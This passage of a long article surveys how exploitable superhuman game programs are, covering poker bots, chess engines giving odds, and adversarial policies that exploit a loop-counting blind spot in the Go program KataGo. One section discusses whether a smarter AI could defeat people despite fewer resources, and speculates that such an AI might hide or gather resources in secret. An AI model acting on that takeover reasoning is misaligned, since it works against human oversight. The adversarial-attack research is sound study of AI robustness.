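or about 1 mbb a hand. Bowling and colleagues call a game "essentially solved" when a strategy's exploitability is below this threshold, and Cepheus just qualifies. Its lifelong opponent could expect to finish about 60,000 big blinds ahead, but with a standard deviation of about 39,000, and would still have roughly a 6% chance of finishing behind.

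People who played Cepheus did not come close to this. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017), in an extended version of the paper with the same title, analysed over 3.5 million hands from a website where visitors could play Cepheus and inspect its strategy. They ranked the 821 usernames with at least 500 hands by their results on half of those hands, then measured their results on the other half, so that lucky players would not be mistaken for strong ones. The best fifth lost 87 mbb a hand and the worst fifth lost 225.

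### Polaris: a narrow win and a large weakness

Cepheus is hard to exploit because it has almost no errors. Polaris, an earlier limit hold'em program from the University of Alberta, had many errors and narrowly lost a match against professionals in 2007. An improved version narrowly won in 2008.

Nobody knew at the time how exploitable it was. Johanson and colleagues estimated that the standard calculation would take ten years even at three billion positions a second. They found a shortcut, which was to go through the game from the viewpoint of a spectator who sees only the bets and the shared cards, and to evaluate all the hands a player might hold together. With some further savings, 72 processors could do the calculation in just over a day. Bowling and colleagues later put the results for several programs beside their losses to Cepheus:

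| Program | Loss to its best response (mbb) | Loss to Cepheus (mbb) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9 |

The best response to Polaris would have won 235 mbb a hand, nearly five times what a professional hopes to win. By the same arithmetic as before, an opponent who used it would have had a 95% chance of being ahead after only about 1,200 hands, or six hours of play. Polaris could still beat professionals because they did not have the best response and could not compute it from what they saw at the table. Polaris also drew on five different strategies in the 2008 match, with exploitabilities between 227 and 264 mbb a hand. A later program was exploitable for 135 mbb a hand, and Johanson and colleagues thought that even this much would probably be unachievable for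 an adversary who did not know the program's complete strategy beforehand.

Cepheus plays almost perfectly, but it won less than a tenth of what the best response would have won from Polaris because it does not look for frequency mistakes. Hyperborean 2009 lost less to Cepheus than its predecessors did but was far more exploitable, because its makers had solved parts of the game separately, which guaranteed nothing about the strategy as a whole. A program's results against strong opponents are therefore a poor measure of its exploitability.

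### Local best response

No-limit hold'em has over $10^{160}$ decision points, too many for anyone to compute an exact best response. The leading programs of the mid-2010s used the solution to a smaller game that treated similar hands as identical and allowed only a few bet sizes. If an opponent bet $101, the program might respond as if the bet had been $100.

In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) tested such programs against a simple opponent called local best response, which can look up how often the program would take any action with any hand. It starts each hand by treating every pair of private cards the program could hold as equally likely, then updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule after each of the program's actions. For example, if the program makes a certain bet 80% of the time with a pair of aces but 10% of the time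 with a seven and a two, seeing that bet multiplies the odds of the aces relative to the seven and two by eight.

Local best response chooses its own action by looking only one step ahead and assuming that nobody will bet again. Suppose the pot holds 10 big blinds, there is no bet to call, and local best response has a 30% chance of winning with its hand. Checking (passing without a bet) is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 big blinds. If local best response bets 10, the program being tested will fold 60% of the time, and local best response has a 20% chance of beating the remaining hands. Betting is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 10) = 4.4 big blinds, so local best response bluffs. The program is at least as exploitable as this crude method's winnings show.

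Lisý and Bowling tested two University of Alberta programs along with Slumbot and Act1, which came second and third in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The top three programs in that competition had finished less than 24 mbb a hand apart. Local best response won about 3,300 mbb a hand from Act1, 4,000 from Slumbot and as much as 5,000 from one of the Alberta programs. Each of the four programs would have lost less than a quarter as much if it had folded every hand.

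Local best response made most of its winnings when it could only fold, call, bet the size of the pot or bet everything. The programs' simplified games nearly always included those bets, so the main fault was how they grouped hands. A program that distinguished every hand, but whose simplified game included only those few bets, had a different weakness. Local best response lost 536 mbb a hand to that program when limited to the same bets, and won 2,403 mbb a hand when it could use other sizes.

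These programs had not beaten top professionals, so Polaris is the better example of a program that people could not exploit despite its large errors. The experiment does show that exploiting a program depends heavily on access to its strategy. An opponent that looked one step ahead won several big blinds a hand because it could look up what the program would do with every possible hand. A person at the table sees the program's bets, but sees its cards only when a hand reaches a showdown.

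Later programs reduced the weakness by recalculating their strategy during play. DeepStack, which has beaten professionals at no-limit hold'em, does this for the current situation at each decision. *DeepStack* (2017) reports that local best response lost more than 350 mbb a hand to the program. A method that looks further ahead might still find a weakness, so this result does not establish that DeepStack is hard to exploit.

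### Libratus and its overnight repairs

In January 2017 the no-limit program Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four leading professionals, who shared a prize pool of $200,000. Brown and Sandholm report in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that it won by an average of 147 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand.

Libratus had a precomputed strategy for the first two betting rounds, with many bet sizes and no grouping of hands. From the third round on, or earlier if little of the hand remained, it computed a more detailed strategy during play. If the opponent then bet an unexpected amount, Libratus solved the rest of the hand with that exact bet included. In a poker variant small enough to measure exploitability exactly, this technique cut it from 1,465 mbb to 119 mbb.

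In the first two betting rounds, however, Libratus usually rounded an unfamiliar bet to the nearest size in its strategy, and the professionals could look for sizes that it handled badly. Each night, Libratus ranked the bet sizes they had used in the first round by how common they were and how far they were from any size in its strategy. It then computed proper responses to about three of them, the most its computers could usually handle in 24 hours, and added those that were ready by morning. The professionals' search for weaknesses thus helped determine which parts of the strategy were repaired, and the repairs worked against any opponent.

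This is close to what Yudkowsky's argument predicts for errors that people begin to exploit. But Brown and Sandholm had foreseen this kind of gap and built a procedure to fill it by adding responses to missing bet sizes. The procedure would not have fixed other kinds of flaws.

Libratus made almost no attempt to exploit its opponents' habits, because doing so would have made it exploitable. In tests against an earlier program, Brown and Sandholm found that removing rarely used actions from the precomputed strategy improved its results. The full program did not do this in the later betting rounds because it makes play more predictable, which a professional might exploit even though an opponent that never adapts could not.

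### Pluribus and the limits of the guarantee

With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer protects the player who uses it. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* with a game in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, and there are infinitely many. If each player picks a point from a different equilibrium, the players may end up close together.

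The program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em. Over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, it won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25. In another 10,000 hands, each with one professional against five copies of Pluribus, the program won an average of 32 thousandths per hand, with a standard error of 15.

Pluribus never adapted to its opponents, so anyone who found a weakness could have kept using it. Players in the first experiment kept the same aliases so that they could track one another's habits. The program's results held fairly steady over the 12 days, which Brown and Sandholm take as a sign that the professionals found no exploitable weakness. The evidence is modest because a slow decline over so few hands would be hard to distinguish from bad luck.

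Programs for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II beat top players at first, but people learned to beat them as they gained experience. Brown and Sandholm suggest that this may be because the programs' training methods were not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. Pluribus had no such guarantee either, and its opponents had less than two weeks to learn to beat it.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

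Exact measurements of exploitability still come mostly from small games. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) uses Leduc hold'em, which has six cards and 288 situations. One set of test opponents had no single glaring blunder, yet a best response would win between 0.20 and 1.84 chips a hand from them. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) estimates the exploitability of Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker, by training opponents against frozen copies of it, as other researchers have done with Go programs. Each opponent won about 0.25 units a round against the more advanced copies.

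Recent comparisons in full no-limit hold'em are mostly head-to-head. The company GTO Wizard's program beat Slumbot by 194 mbb a hand over 150,000 hands. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) describes a program, trained on a single graphics processor, that plays about as well as the latest Slumbot. Provost and colleagues describe the GTO Wizard program's exploitability as close to zero, but beating Slumbot doesn't prove that, for the same reason that Hyperborean 2009's results against Cepheus were misleading.

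Provost and colleagues also had general-purpose language models play 5,000 hands each against the company's program. The best of them, a version of GPT-5.3, lost 160 mbb a hand, while GPT-4 lost 1,362. Because the program does not adapt to its opponents, these losses reflect only value mistakes. The researchers think the models are probably much more exploitable than these losses indicate, since they tend to play a given hand the same way every time. For instance, when an opponent opened with a raise, GPT-5.3 reraised only with its very best hands. A person could notice this habit without a computer and fold all but the strongest hands whenever GPT-5.3 reraised.

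## Chess: engine errors and how large a head start humans need

Johanson and colleagues computed a best response to the poker program Polaris, but nobody can do this for a chess program. Databases do give the correct move in every chess position with few enough pieces, so researchers can count a program's errors in those positions. Chess players also have an old custom of giving odds, in which the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. The handicap at which a program and a strong human player score equally measures how far ahead the program is.

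### Endgames with known answers

An endgame tablebase is a database that gives the result of perfect play, and the moves that lead to it, for every chess position with at most seven pieces, including the kings. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection*, used tablebases to check Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learned chess by playing against itself.

Leela's neural network gives each legal move a probability of being the best one and estimates who is winning. The program can play the most probable move at once or first search through possible continuations. Its search effort is the number of positions it examines before moving, called visits. Haque and colleagues counted a move as a mistake only if it changed the result, for example by turning a win into a draw. The six four-piece endgames they tested contain about 20.6 million positions in which a mistake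 is possible.

| Network | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with 400 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 10% | 0.8% |
| Best available in May 2021 | 0.23% | 0.0035% |

With search, the stronger network made 714 mistakes, about one in every 29,000 positions. More than half came in endgames where each side had a king and one pawn. When positions were grouped by their distance from checkmate, the network alone erred more often in groups with few positions. An opponent who can steer the game into unusual positions may therefore meet more mistakes than average.

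More search usually improves Leela's play, but a small amount can make it worse. In one position a pawn move wins and a king move only draws. The network gives the pawn move a slightly higher probability, 35.6% against 34.8%, so Leela plays it without search. But the network also gives the king move a better evaluation, which leads Leela to play that move when it searches with up to 1,600 visits. At about 2,200 visits the search is deep enough to confirm that the pawn move wins, and from 2,700 Leela plays it again. In another position the network was wrong from the start, and Leela needed about 12,000 visits to correct the error.

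In early 2023, Sadmine, Husna and Müller made a similar comparison in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero*, using positions with up to five pieces and including Leela's main rival, Stockfish. Without search, Stockfish's network spoiled 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, while Leela's spoiled 1.32% and 1.07%. The researchers repeated four of the endgames with a small search, and both engines made far fewer mistakes.

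Some of the errors had a pattern that a club player could describe. When White had a queen and a rook against a single pawn, 87% of the mistakes by Stockfish's network came in positions where White was attacking the pawn. People rarely miss the chance to take such a pawn. But the network made these mistakes without search, which Stockfish always uses in a real game.

Both studies tested old versions, and the programs have improved since. An engine can also consult a tablebase during play, which removes errors of this kind. With more than seven pieces, nobody has a complete set of right answers, so testers must rely on indirect signs of error, such as different evaluations of equivalent positions.

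People can occasionally see an engine's error unaided. In a game between Stockfish and Leela in April 2025, Stockfish evaluated its position as an almost certain win. Leela then gave up its queen to build a fortress, a position that the stronger side cannot break into. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) comments that humans can readily see that the fortress holds, since Stockfish's queen and rooks had no way in. The game ended in a draw after 132 moves, though Stockfish won the match. To exploit this weakness, a person would have to survive long enough to build a fortress, and would then only draw.

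### Playing without a rook

Nineteen strong players played versions of Leela in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025. Leela started without a rook in 31 of the 38 games. It won 18 of those 31, drew 8 and lost 5, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*. Each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, and could win prize money. Leela moved at blitz speed, as if it had only a few minutes for the whole game, and played up to 12 games at once on a home computer.

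Leela scored 22 points out of 31, or 71%, which corresponds to an Elo rating about 155 points above its opponents' average. That average was 2166, so Leela without a rook performed like a player rated 2321, about the level of a FIDE master, the title two steps below grandmaster. Many of its opponents were teenagers or not much older, and improving young players are often stronger than their ratings, so Leela may have done better than this figure indicates.

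Every human who won a rook-odds game had an accuracy of at least 97%, as measured by the chess site Lichess, which uses Stockfish to judge how much each move gives away. Some players lost with accuracies of 90 to 92%. This gap partly reflects how accuracy is measured, because a player who throws away a large advantage cannot score very high. Still, the losers had mostly played well. Typically, Leela gradually reduced its disadvantage until the human made one serious error that made the game close, and then won because the human made further small errors. The five winners simplified into endgames they could win.

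### Faster games and larger handicaps

People do much worse with less time. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the handicap programs, has reported many of the results on a computer-chess forum. *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Kaufman, 2025) covers 16 blitz games in which Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players in the world, started a knight ahead. He won the first game, drew two and lost the other 13. Other players in the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 games against the same version of Leela. A few weeks later Nakamura also lost a match in which he started a rook ahead. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) describes this match as closer than the first, but not by as much as many people might have expected.

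These are some of the main results, with the time each human had for the whole game and the seconds added for each move:

| Human side | Leela's handicap | Time | Score, Leela first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksandr Lenderman, 2024 | Knight | 15 min + 10 s | 15–3 |
| Joel Benjamin, 2025 | Knight | Classical | 3.5–4.5 |
| Hikaru Nakamura, May 2025 | Knight | 3 min + 2 s | 14–2 |
| Hikaru Nakamura, mid-2025 | Rook | 3 min + 2 s | 9.5–4.5 |
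| Jerusalem players, 2025 | Rook | 90 min + 30 s | 22–9 |
| Jeffery Xiong, 2026 | Queen for knight | 3 min + 1 s | 14–20 |

Lenderman and Benjamin are both grandmasters. *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (Leela Chess Zero, 2024) contrasts Leela's result against Lenderman with that of an earlier program, Komodo Dragon, which had won only 3 of 21 knight-odds games against grandmasters and lost 10. Benjamin had much more time than Lenderman. Leela was limited to 20,000 visits a move in the Benjamin match, according to Naphth's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). Benjamin won the first two games, and according to the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, Leela saved the last one from a losing endgame.

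The queen-for-knight match was part of a public challenge. In March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player with a strong blitz rating to win a series of 30 consecutive games in which Leela gave up its queen and the human gave up a knight. Leela scored over 86% in 300 early games, and Kaufman then gave the players an extra second per move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games under the new limit, but only Xiong finished with a winning score. He had lost on the first day and credited his later success to practice against the full queen-odds program. The runner-up scored 25 against Leela's 32. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, since it often closed the position so that the human had to give back material to make progress. Kaufman then opened a challenge at odds of two knights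 and expected that it would take another of the world's best blitz players to win it.

In *Queen for Knight challenge* (Kaufman, 2026), a chess programmer objected that blitz proves little because people make simple oversights with so little time. Kaufman agreed that the program would perform several hundred points lower in long games, but said that titled players seldom agree to play those for small prizes. The rook-odds results support this estimate. Leela performed at 2909 in blitz against top-50 grandmasters and at 2321 in Jerusalem. For classical chess, the Jerusalem report puts the break-even point at a rating of about 2400 for rook odds and 2600 for knight odds. At most a few thousand people are that strong, so almost everyone would need a larger head start.

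### Why an ordinary engine gives odds badly

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal asked how much extra material could make up for a lack of skill. With a rating of about 1100, titotal needed around 20 games to draw against Stockfish at rook odds (the engine starts without one rook) and another 30 to beat it. A commenter on the post with a Lichess rating of about 2100 had beaten Stockfish at the same odds on the first attempt.

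Stockfish is far stronger than any human, but it chooses moves as if its opponent will reply perfectly, which can make a game it is losing easier for a human to win. Another commenter noticed that in lost endgames Stockfish often runs its king away from its other pieces. This delays checkmate the longest against perfect play, but it leaves those pieces undefended even when the opponent may not know how to finish the game.

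Leela's ordinary networks had little training on positions with missing pieces. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) describes how they played as if missing bishops were still on the board, neglecting the weak pawns that resulted. The developers first introduced a setting called contempt, which specifies how much weaker the opponent is. The grandmaster Sadler explains in *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler* that Leela then sharpens its play to suit the difference in rating. The developers later trained networks for odds games against a program that imitated strong human players. According to *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, these networks proved much stronger at odds than contempt alone.

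### Choosing moves for a fallible opponent

Suppose safe play would give a program a 30% chance of winning. It could instead set a trap, which would raise the chance to 80% if the opponent fell for it but lower it to 10% if not. Setting the trap would be a mistake against an opponent certain to see it. Against one who falls for it 40% of the time, the program's chance is 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 10 = 38%, so it should set the trap. Setting the trap breaks even against an opponent who falls for it two times in seven.

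An ordinary search tends to reject such traps once it becomes deep enough, because it concentrates more and more on the opponent's best reply. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) limits this concentration. At each position where the opponent is to move, the program searches normally for a fixed number of visits, then samples replies in the proportions those visits produced. If the limit is five visits, with three to a tempting capture and two to the right answer, the program treats the capture as 60% likely, even if a longer search would show that it loses. The program still searches for its own best moves in the usual way.

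Joshi compared the two methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

| Visits per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, Leela did worse at 20,000 visits than at 800, because it increasingly played as if its opponent were perfect. With search-contempt, the additional visits kept helping. Search-contempt improved the handicap programs' results against people online by about 150 rating points.

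The blog post *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* gives examples of the resulting style. Leela retreats a knight to avoid an exchange, although the retreat worsens its position and an equally strong opponent would probably punish it. Leela also chooses odd pawn structures that its opponents have seldom played. This style is the opposite of Libratus's cautious policy in poker.

Some moves that set traps are errors by the standard of a tablebase, since they can turn a draw into a loss. But an ideally rational agent that knew its opponent was fallible would set traps too. So a program can be further from perfect chess than Stockfish but closer to ideally rational play against a human. In these cases, counting departures from perfect play overstates how much a human can exploit.

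Not all of Leela's unusual moves depend on human weaknesses. When a forum member suggested that they would work less well against other engines, Kaufman replied that avoiding even trades is good policy against any opponent when you have less material, because being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4. In the team's tests, the handicap programs were also much better than ordinary engines at giving odds to programs trained on human games, though their advantage was probably smaller against traditional engines.

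People use the same approach against weaker players. Commenters on titotal's experiment noted that Nakamura had reached a rating of 2500 on chess.com while deliberately losing his queen in every game. The main developer of KataGo, a leading Go program, described a way to teach a program this kind of play without teaching it tricks that work against only one opponent. In some of KataGo's training games, one side gets up to eight times as much search as the other, and both sides receive this information. The same network plays both sides, so if the stronger side finds a trick that works too well, the weaker side learns to avoid it.

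Joshi also found that search-contempt leads a program into positions that it misjudges. In one game, the program preferred a pawn advance to a rook move that would have kept the position level. The network's first estimate of the position after the advance was 0.004, on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), but the true value was about −0.82. Training on such positions might correct the network's errors before an opponent finds them. Joshi suggested that this could make programs less vulnerable to adversarial policies (strategies trained to beat one particular agent), but did not test the idea.

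### The draw that Leela allows

People had played over a million games against Leela's handicap programs by December 2025, and the most useful weakness they found is that Leela often allows a draw by repetition when it is well behind. Leela is configured for an opponent strong enough to score 50% at the given odds. If the opening goes badly, a draw is therefore better than its estimated result from playing on, even if the actual opponent would probably lose later.

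In Jerusalem, weaker players accepted these draws while stronger ones played on, which helps explain why Leela had a better performance rating against titled opponents. Participants in the queen-for-knight challenge also found draws fairly easy to get, but needed wins to earn the prize.

The method can be simple. In July 2025, an amateur on Kaufman's forum, rated 2082 on Lichess, posted three drawn blitz games against the rook-odds program. In the two longer games, the amateur closed the position and then mostly moved the king back and forth between two squares while Leela shuffled its own pieces. One of these games lasted 125 moves.

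Three selected games do not establish how often this works. But top-50 grandmasters scored only about 25% at rook odds in blitz, so anyone who could draw every game would score twice as well as they did. People can exploit this directional bias without a computer. It helps a great deal when a draw is enough for the human, but doesn't help when the human must win. Leela's developers know about the bias and could presumably reduce it by lowering their estimate of the opponent, though Leela would then take more risks against strong players.

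### Human judgement in correspondence chess

Correspondence chess players may use engines freely and can spend days or weeks on a move. This gives them time to look for errors in an engine's recommendations, so if people could still find any, their judgement should help here.

Human judgement still helped in correspondence chess not long ago. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, describes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* a game in which the engines of the time recommended castling and heading for an endgame a pawn ahead, which was a draw because the defender could set up a blockade. Edwards instead played a rook move that led to a different endgame, which was winning, though the engines could not search far enough ahead to detect the win.

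Newer engines make far fewer errors that humans can exploit. Edwards won the world title with only two wins, one of which came from a clerical error. He thought the main remaining hope was slow manoeuvring in positions with fixed pawns, and tried this in the final against Sergey Osipov. He planned to make Osipov push one pawn down the board until White could break through on the other side. After dozens of moves, the pawn had advanced only part of the way. Edwards believed he could force it further, but only by playing more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, which would allow a draw. He tried another plan, but the game was still drawn.

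Humans showed no sign of a revival over the next two years. The 34th world championship final began in December 2024, and by August 2026 players had finished 54% of the games, all of them draws. Tani (2026) noted the draws with regret in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*.

These draws do not prove that the humans contribute nothing, because both sides have human judgement and their contributions may cancel out. A better test would pit a person using an engine against the same engine alone. But if engines still made errors that careful people could regularly turn into wins, some finalists should have benefited. Chess from the normal starting position is probably a draw with good play, so an engine can make many small inaccuracies without losing. Leela's errors matter much more when it starts a rook down, although people still often fail to exploit them.

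### Head starts outside chess

titotal's experiment was a test of the claim that a sufficiently intelligent AI could overcome any disadvantage in resources. Stockfish could not reliably beat an amateur at queen odds, so the claim is evidently false for at least one superhuman program and one disadvantage. But the later Leela programs considerably weaken the result. In blitz, players below the level of a FIDE master usually lose to Leela even with an extra queen. Chess itself had not changed, and Stockfish was already far stronger than its opponent. Developers had simply built programs for the task of winning from behind.

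A handicap measured against one program is a poor guide to what people would need against another, because a better program might exploit human errors more fully. The matches also underestimate how well people could do with more time to think or better preparation. Although the three-minute match was very one-sided, Kaufman guessed that Nakamura would be about level at knight odds with ten minutes and five extra seconds a move.

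Several commenters thought chess too unlike real conflict for the size of the handicap to mean much. Chess players take turns, so a fast program must wait for a slow opponent, whereas an AI in the world could act many times before people responded. There are also far more possible actions in the world than on a chessboard. A smarter agent with fewer resources would have reason to hide, make alliances or gather resources in secret, while a chess program has to start the game at once with all its pieces in view.

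Other differences favour the humans. One commenter compared acting in the world to predicting the weather, where small unknowns soon overwhelm any advantage in reasoning. Greater intelligence may then help on average over a long time but not decide a single contest. People can also change the rules during a conflict. When someone suggested that forged money could bring down an economy, a commenter replied that governments could restore earlier bank balances and issue more secure notes. Another pointed out that an AI caught early would still depend on people for electricity and computers, and that its intelligence would not protect its servers from a missile.

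A moderator who recommended the post made a narrower case for such experiments, arguing that people might have enough of a head start to defeat an AI only somewhat more capable than they are, even if a vastly superhuman one could win from an extreme disadvantage. Benjamin beat Leela with an extra knight and enough time, which supports the idea that such thresholds exist. But a threshold may not hold for long, since Komodo Dragon usually lost to grandmasters at knight odds, while Leela beat Lenderman 15–3.

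## Go: a blind spot that lets people beat superhuman programs

In chess, most people need a large head start to beat the best programs. In Go, an amateur expert has beaten superhuman programs on even terms, and once won even after giving the program a large head start. The method exploits a blind spot, a class of situations that an otherwise strong agent reliably misjudges. Researchers found it in 2022 by training a second program to look for it, and attempts to fix it have only partly succeeded.

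### Liberties, capture and loops

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of the board. Stones of one colour that are next to each other along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A single stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, and three stones in a row have eight. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and takes it off the board.

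A group is permanently safe if it surrounds two separate empty points, called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both to capture the group, but a stone placed in either one would have no liberties. When two groups that each lack two eyes surround each other, the players race to fill each other's liberties, and the group with fewer liberties usually is captured. Counting liberties is therefore a basic skill, which beginners can do by pointing at the board.

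A cyclic group is a group whose stones form a closed loop around enemy stones. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the website of the researchers who discovered the blind spot, explains how an attacker uses it. The attacker first builds a small group, which the program surrounds. The program's surrounding stones link up into a loop, which the attacker then surrounds from outside. The program has many chances to save the loop, for example by capturing the stones inside it, but it plays elsewhere. It still predicts a win many moves after its position has become hopeless.

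### How KataGo learns

The main target is KataGo, an open-source program that David Wu published in 2019. Amateurs and professionals use it to practise and to analyse their games. Like Leela, it uses a neural network to rate the possible moves and estimate who will win, and it can search ahead before it plays. The search repeatedly follows a line of promising moves to a new position, evaluates that position with the network, and uses the result to update the ratings of the moves that led there.

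KataGo learns by playing against itself. Training adjusts the network's move probabilities towards the moves that the search ranked highest, and its estimates of who will win towards the actual results of the games. A better network improves the next search, which provides better examples for the network to learn from.

By 2022, this training had used the equivalent of more than 15,000 days of computing on a V100 graphics processor. Wang and colleagues estimated that the resulting network was about as strong as a top-100 European player without search, and much stronger than the best humans with 4,096 visits a move. But a program that trains this way learns mainly about positions that two copies of itself tend to reach. If neither copy ever attacks a large loop, the program has no games from which to learn that it misjudges such loops.

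### Small errors in the endgame

Go has no equivalent of chess's endgame tablebases, but an exact solver can find the best moves in certain endgame puzzles where safe stones divide the board into small independent areas. In *Analysing KATAGO*, Husna and Müller (2025) compared KataGo's moves with the solver's. They started with 22 textbook puzzles that White can win by half a point with perfect play, so a single mistake can lose the game.

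With 100 visits, a strong KataGo network chose a winning move in about 74% of these puzzles. It did so in 98% of a larger and easier set of 126 positions, made by playing out some of the puzzles perfectly. In matches against the solver from the easier positions, with 500 visits a move, KataGo kept the win 90.8% of the time. This is lower than its score on single moves, presumably because winning a game can require several correct moves in a row. KataGo kept every win in a second set of positions.

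More search did not always help. In one puzzle, KataGo found a winning move with a small search but switched to a losing move when it searched longer. In another, it never found the only winning move, and after 25,600 visits almost all of its search had gone into a losing move. Husna and Müller noticed that KataGo often chooses a simple capture over a slightly more valuable move.

These errors would be hard for a person to exploit, because they would have to reach the endgame almost level with KataGo and then play it nearly perfectly. The errors that Wang and colleagues found are much larger, and lose KataGo games in which the human is far behind.

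### Training an opponent against a frozen copy

Wang and colleagues trained adversarial policies against KataGo by having an adversary with a randomly initialised network play against KataGo, whose network stayed fixed. The adversary could submit any position to KataGo's network and see the output, but could not inspect the network's internal values.

The method resembles KataGo's own training, with a few changes. The adversary learns only from its own turns, since the aim is to beat KataGo, not imitate it. When the adversary searches ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. A random player would lose every game to a strong opponent, so the adversary first plays against an early version of KataGo and moves on to stronger versions once it wins often enough. Later it plays against versions that search more.

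The first adversary to succeed tricked KataGo into passing too early. Two passes in a row end the game, and the adversary was ahead at that moment under the computer rules KataGo was using. This trick worked only when KataGo searched very little or not at all. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

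They repeated the training against this corrected version, and the new adversary found the attack on loops. Training it took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo had 4,096 visits a move, 82% of 50 games when it had a million, and 72% of 50 games when it had ten million. A search of ten million visits takes more than an hour a move on good home hardware. With only 50 games, the true win rate behind the 72% could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%, so the drop from 82% may be due to chance. But KataGo clearly did better with ten million visits than with 4,096.

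KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of a game it lost this way. Its estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture.

The adversary plays Go badly. It beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, who lose to KataGo. This circular pattern, called non-transitivity, is good evidence that the adversary wins by exploiting a specific weakness, because a program that was better at Go than KataGo would beat the amateurs too.

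### An expert learns the trick

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among Wang's co-authors, studied records of the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. On a public Go server, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot unconnected with the researchers. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine stones at the start. Wang and colleagues write that a human professional given nine stones would win almost every game against any opponent, human or machine.

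Pelrine also beat KataGo and another strong program, Leela Zero, when each had 100,000 visits a move. Other people used the same method against several more programs, including the closed-source FineArt. A person who understood the method could adapt it to a new opponent more easily than the computer adversary that found it. The adversary did much worse against programs it had not trained on, winning only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, partly because it kept predicting KataGo's replies when it was playing a different program.

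### Counting liberties around a loop

Wu has proposed an explanation for the blind spot. KataGo's network was convolutional at the time, so each layer passed information only between neighbouring points. To count the liberties of a long group, the network could pass a running total along its stones, layer by layer.

In a row of three black stones on an otherwise empty part of the board, the end stones have three liberties each and the middle one has two. A running total passed from left to right starts at three, becomes five at the middle stone, and reaches the correct count of eight at the right stone. This method works for any group that branches like a tree, because only one path connects any two of its stones.

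In a loop, the running total comes back to where it started and the network counts the same liberties again. Suppose a loop has six liberties. After one lap, the clockwise and anticlockwise totals are six each, or twelve together. After another lap, they add up to 24. The network would then treat the loop as far from being captured when six more moves would capture it.

A programmer would avoid this mistake by keeping a list of the stones already counted. A network would need more of its capacity to learn something equivalent, and doing so would rarely have improved its play during training. Wu estimated that large loops in real danger occur in fewer than one game in a thousand, so the simpler method almost always gives the right answer.

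Some evidence supports this account. Wu found that KataGo's misjudgement consistently disappeared when he edited a position to break the loop, even if the stones inside remained surrounded. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differed by one stone, only one of which contained a loop. The activity was similar until the 26th layer, where a few components diverged sharply. Later training on loops changed the same components in a similar way.

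However, nobody has shown that the network counts liberties like this, and Wu gave the general explanation a probability of just over 70%. One reader doubted that the explanation could be complete, because KataGo can solve simpler problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that this supported the explanation, since KataGo failed only when there was a large loop.

A later experiment raised a more serious doubt about Wu's explanation, because a program with a different kind of network had the same blind spot. This result counts mainly against the part about the convolutional network, and less against the other part, about how rarely loops come up in self-play.

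### Attempts at repair

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the attack was already under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new KataGo network, even when that network used only 32 visits a move. Wang and colleagues then resumed the adversary's training against the repaired networks, and it began to win again with a slightly different version of the attack.

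Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later KataGo networks and tried two further repairs. These are the main results from both groups, in each case for an attacker trained after the repair was complete:

| Repaired program | Type of attack | KataGo-style visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained positions, May 2023 | Loop | 4,096 | 47% |
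| Trained positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Trained positions, December 2023 | Loop | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained positions, December 2023 | Loop | 65,536 | 27% |
| Trained positions, May 2024 | Larger loop | 65,536 | 56% |
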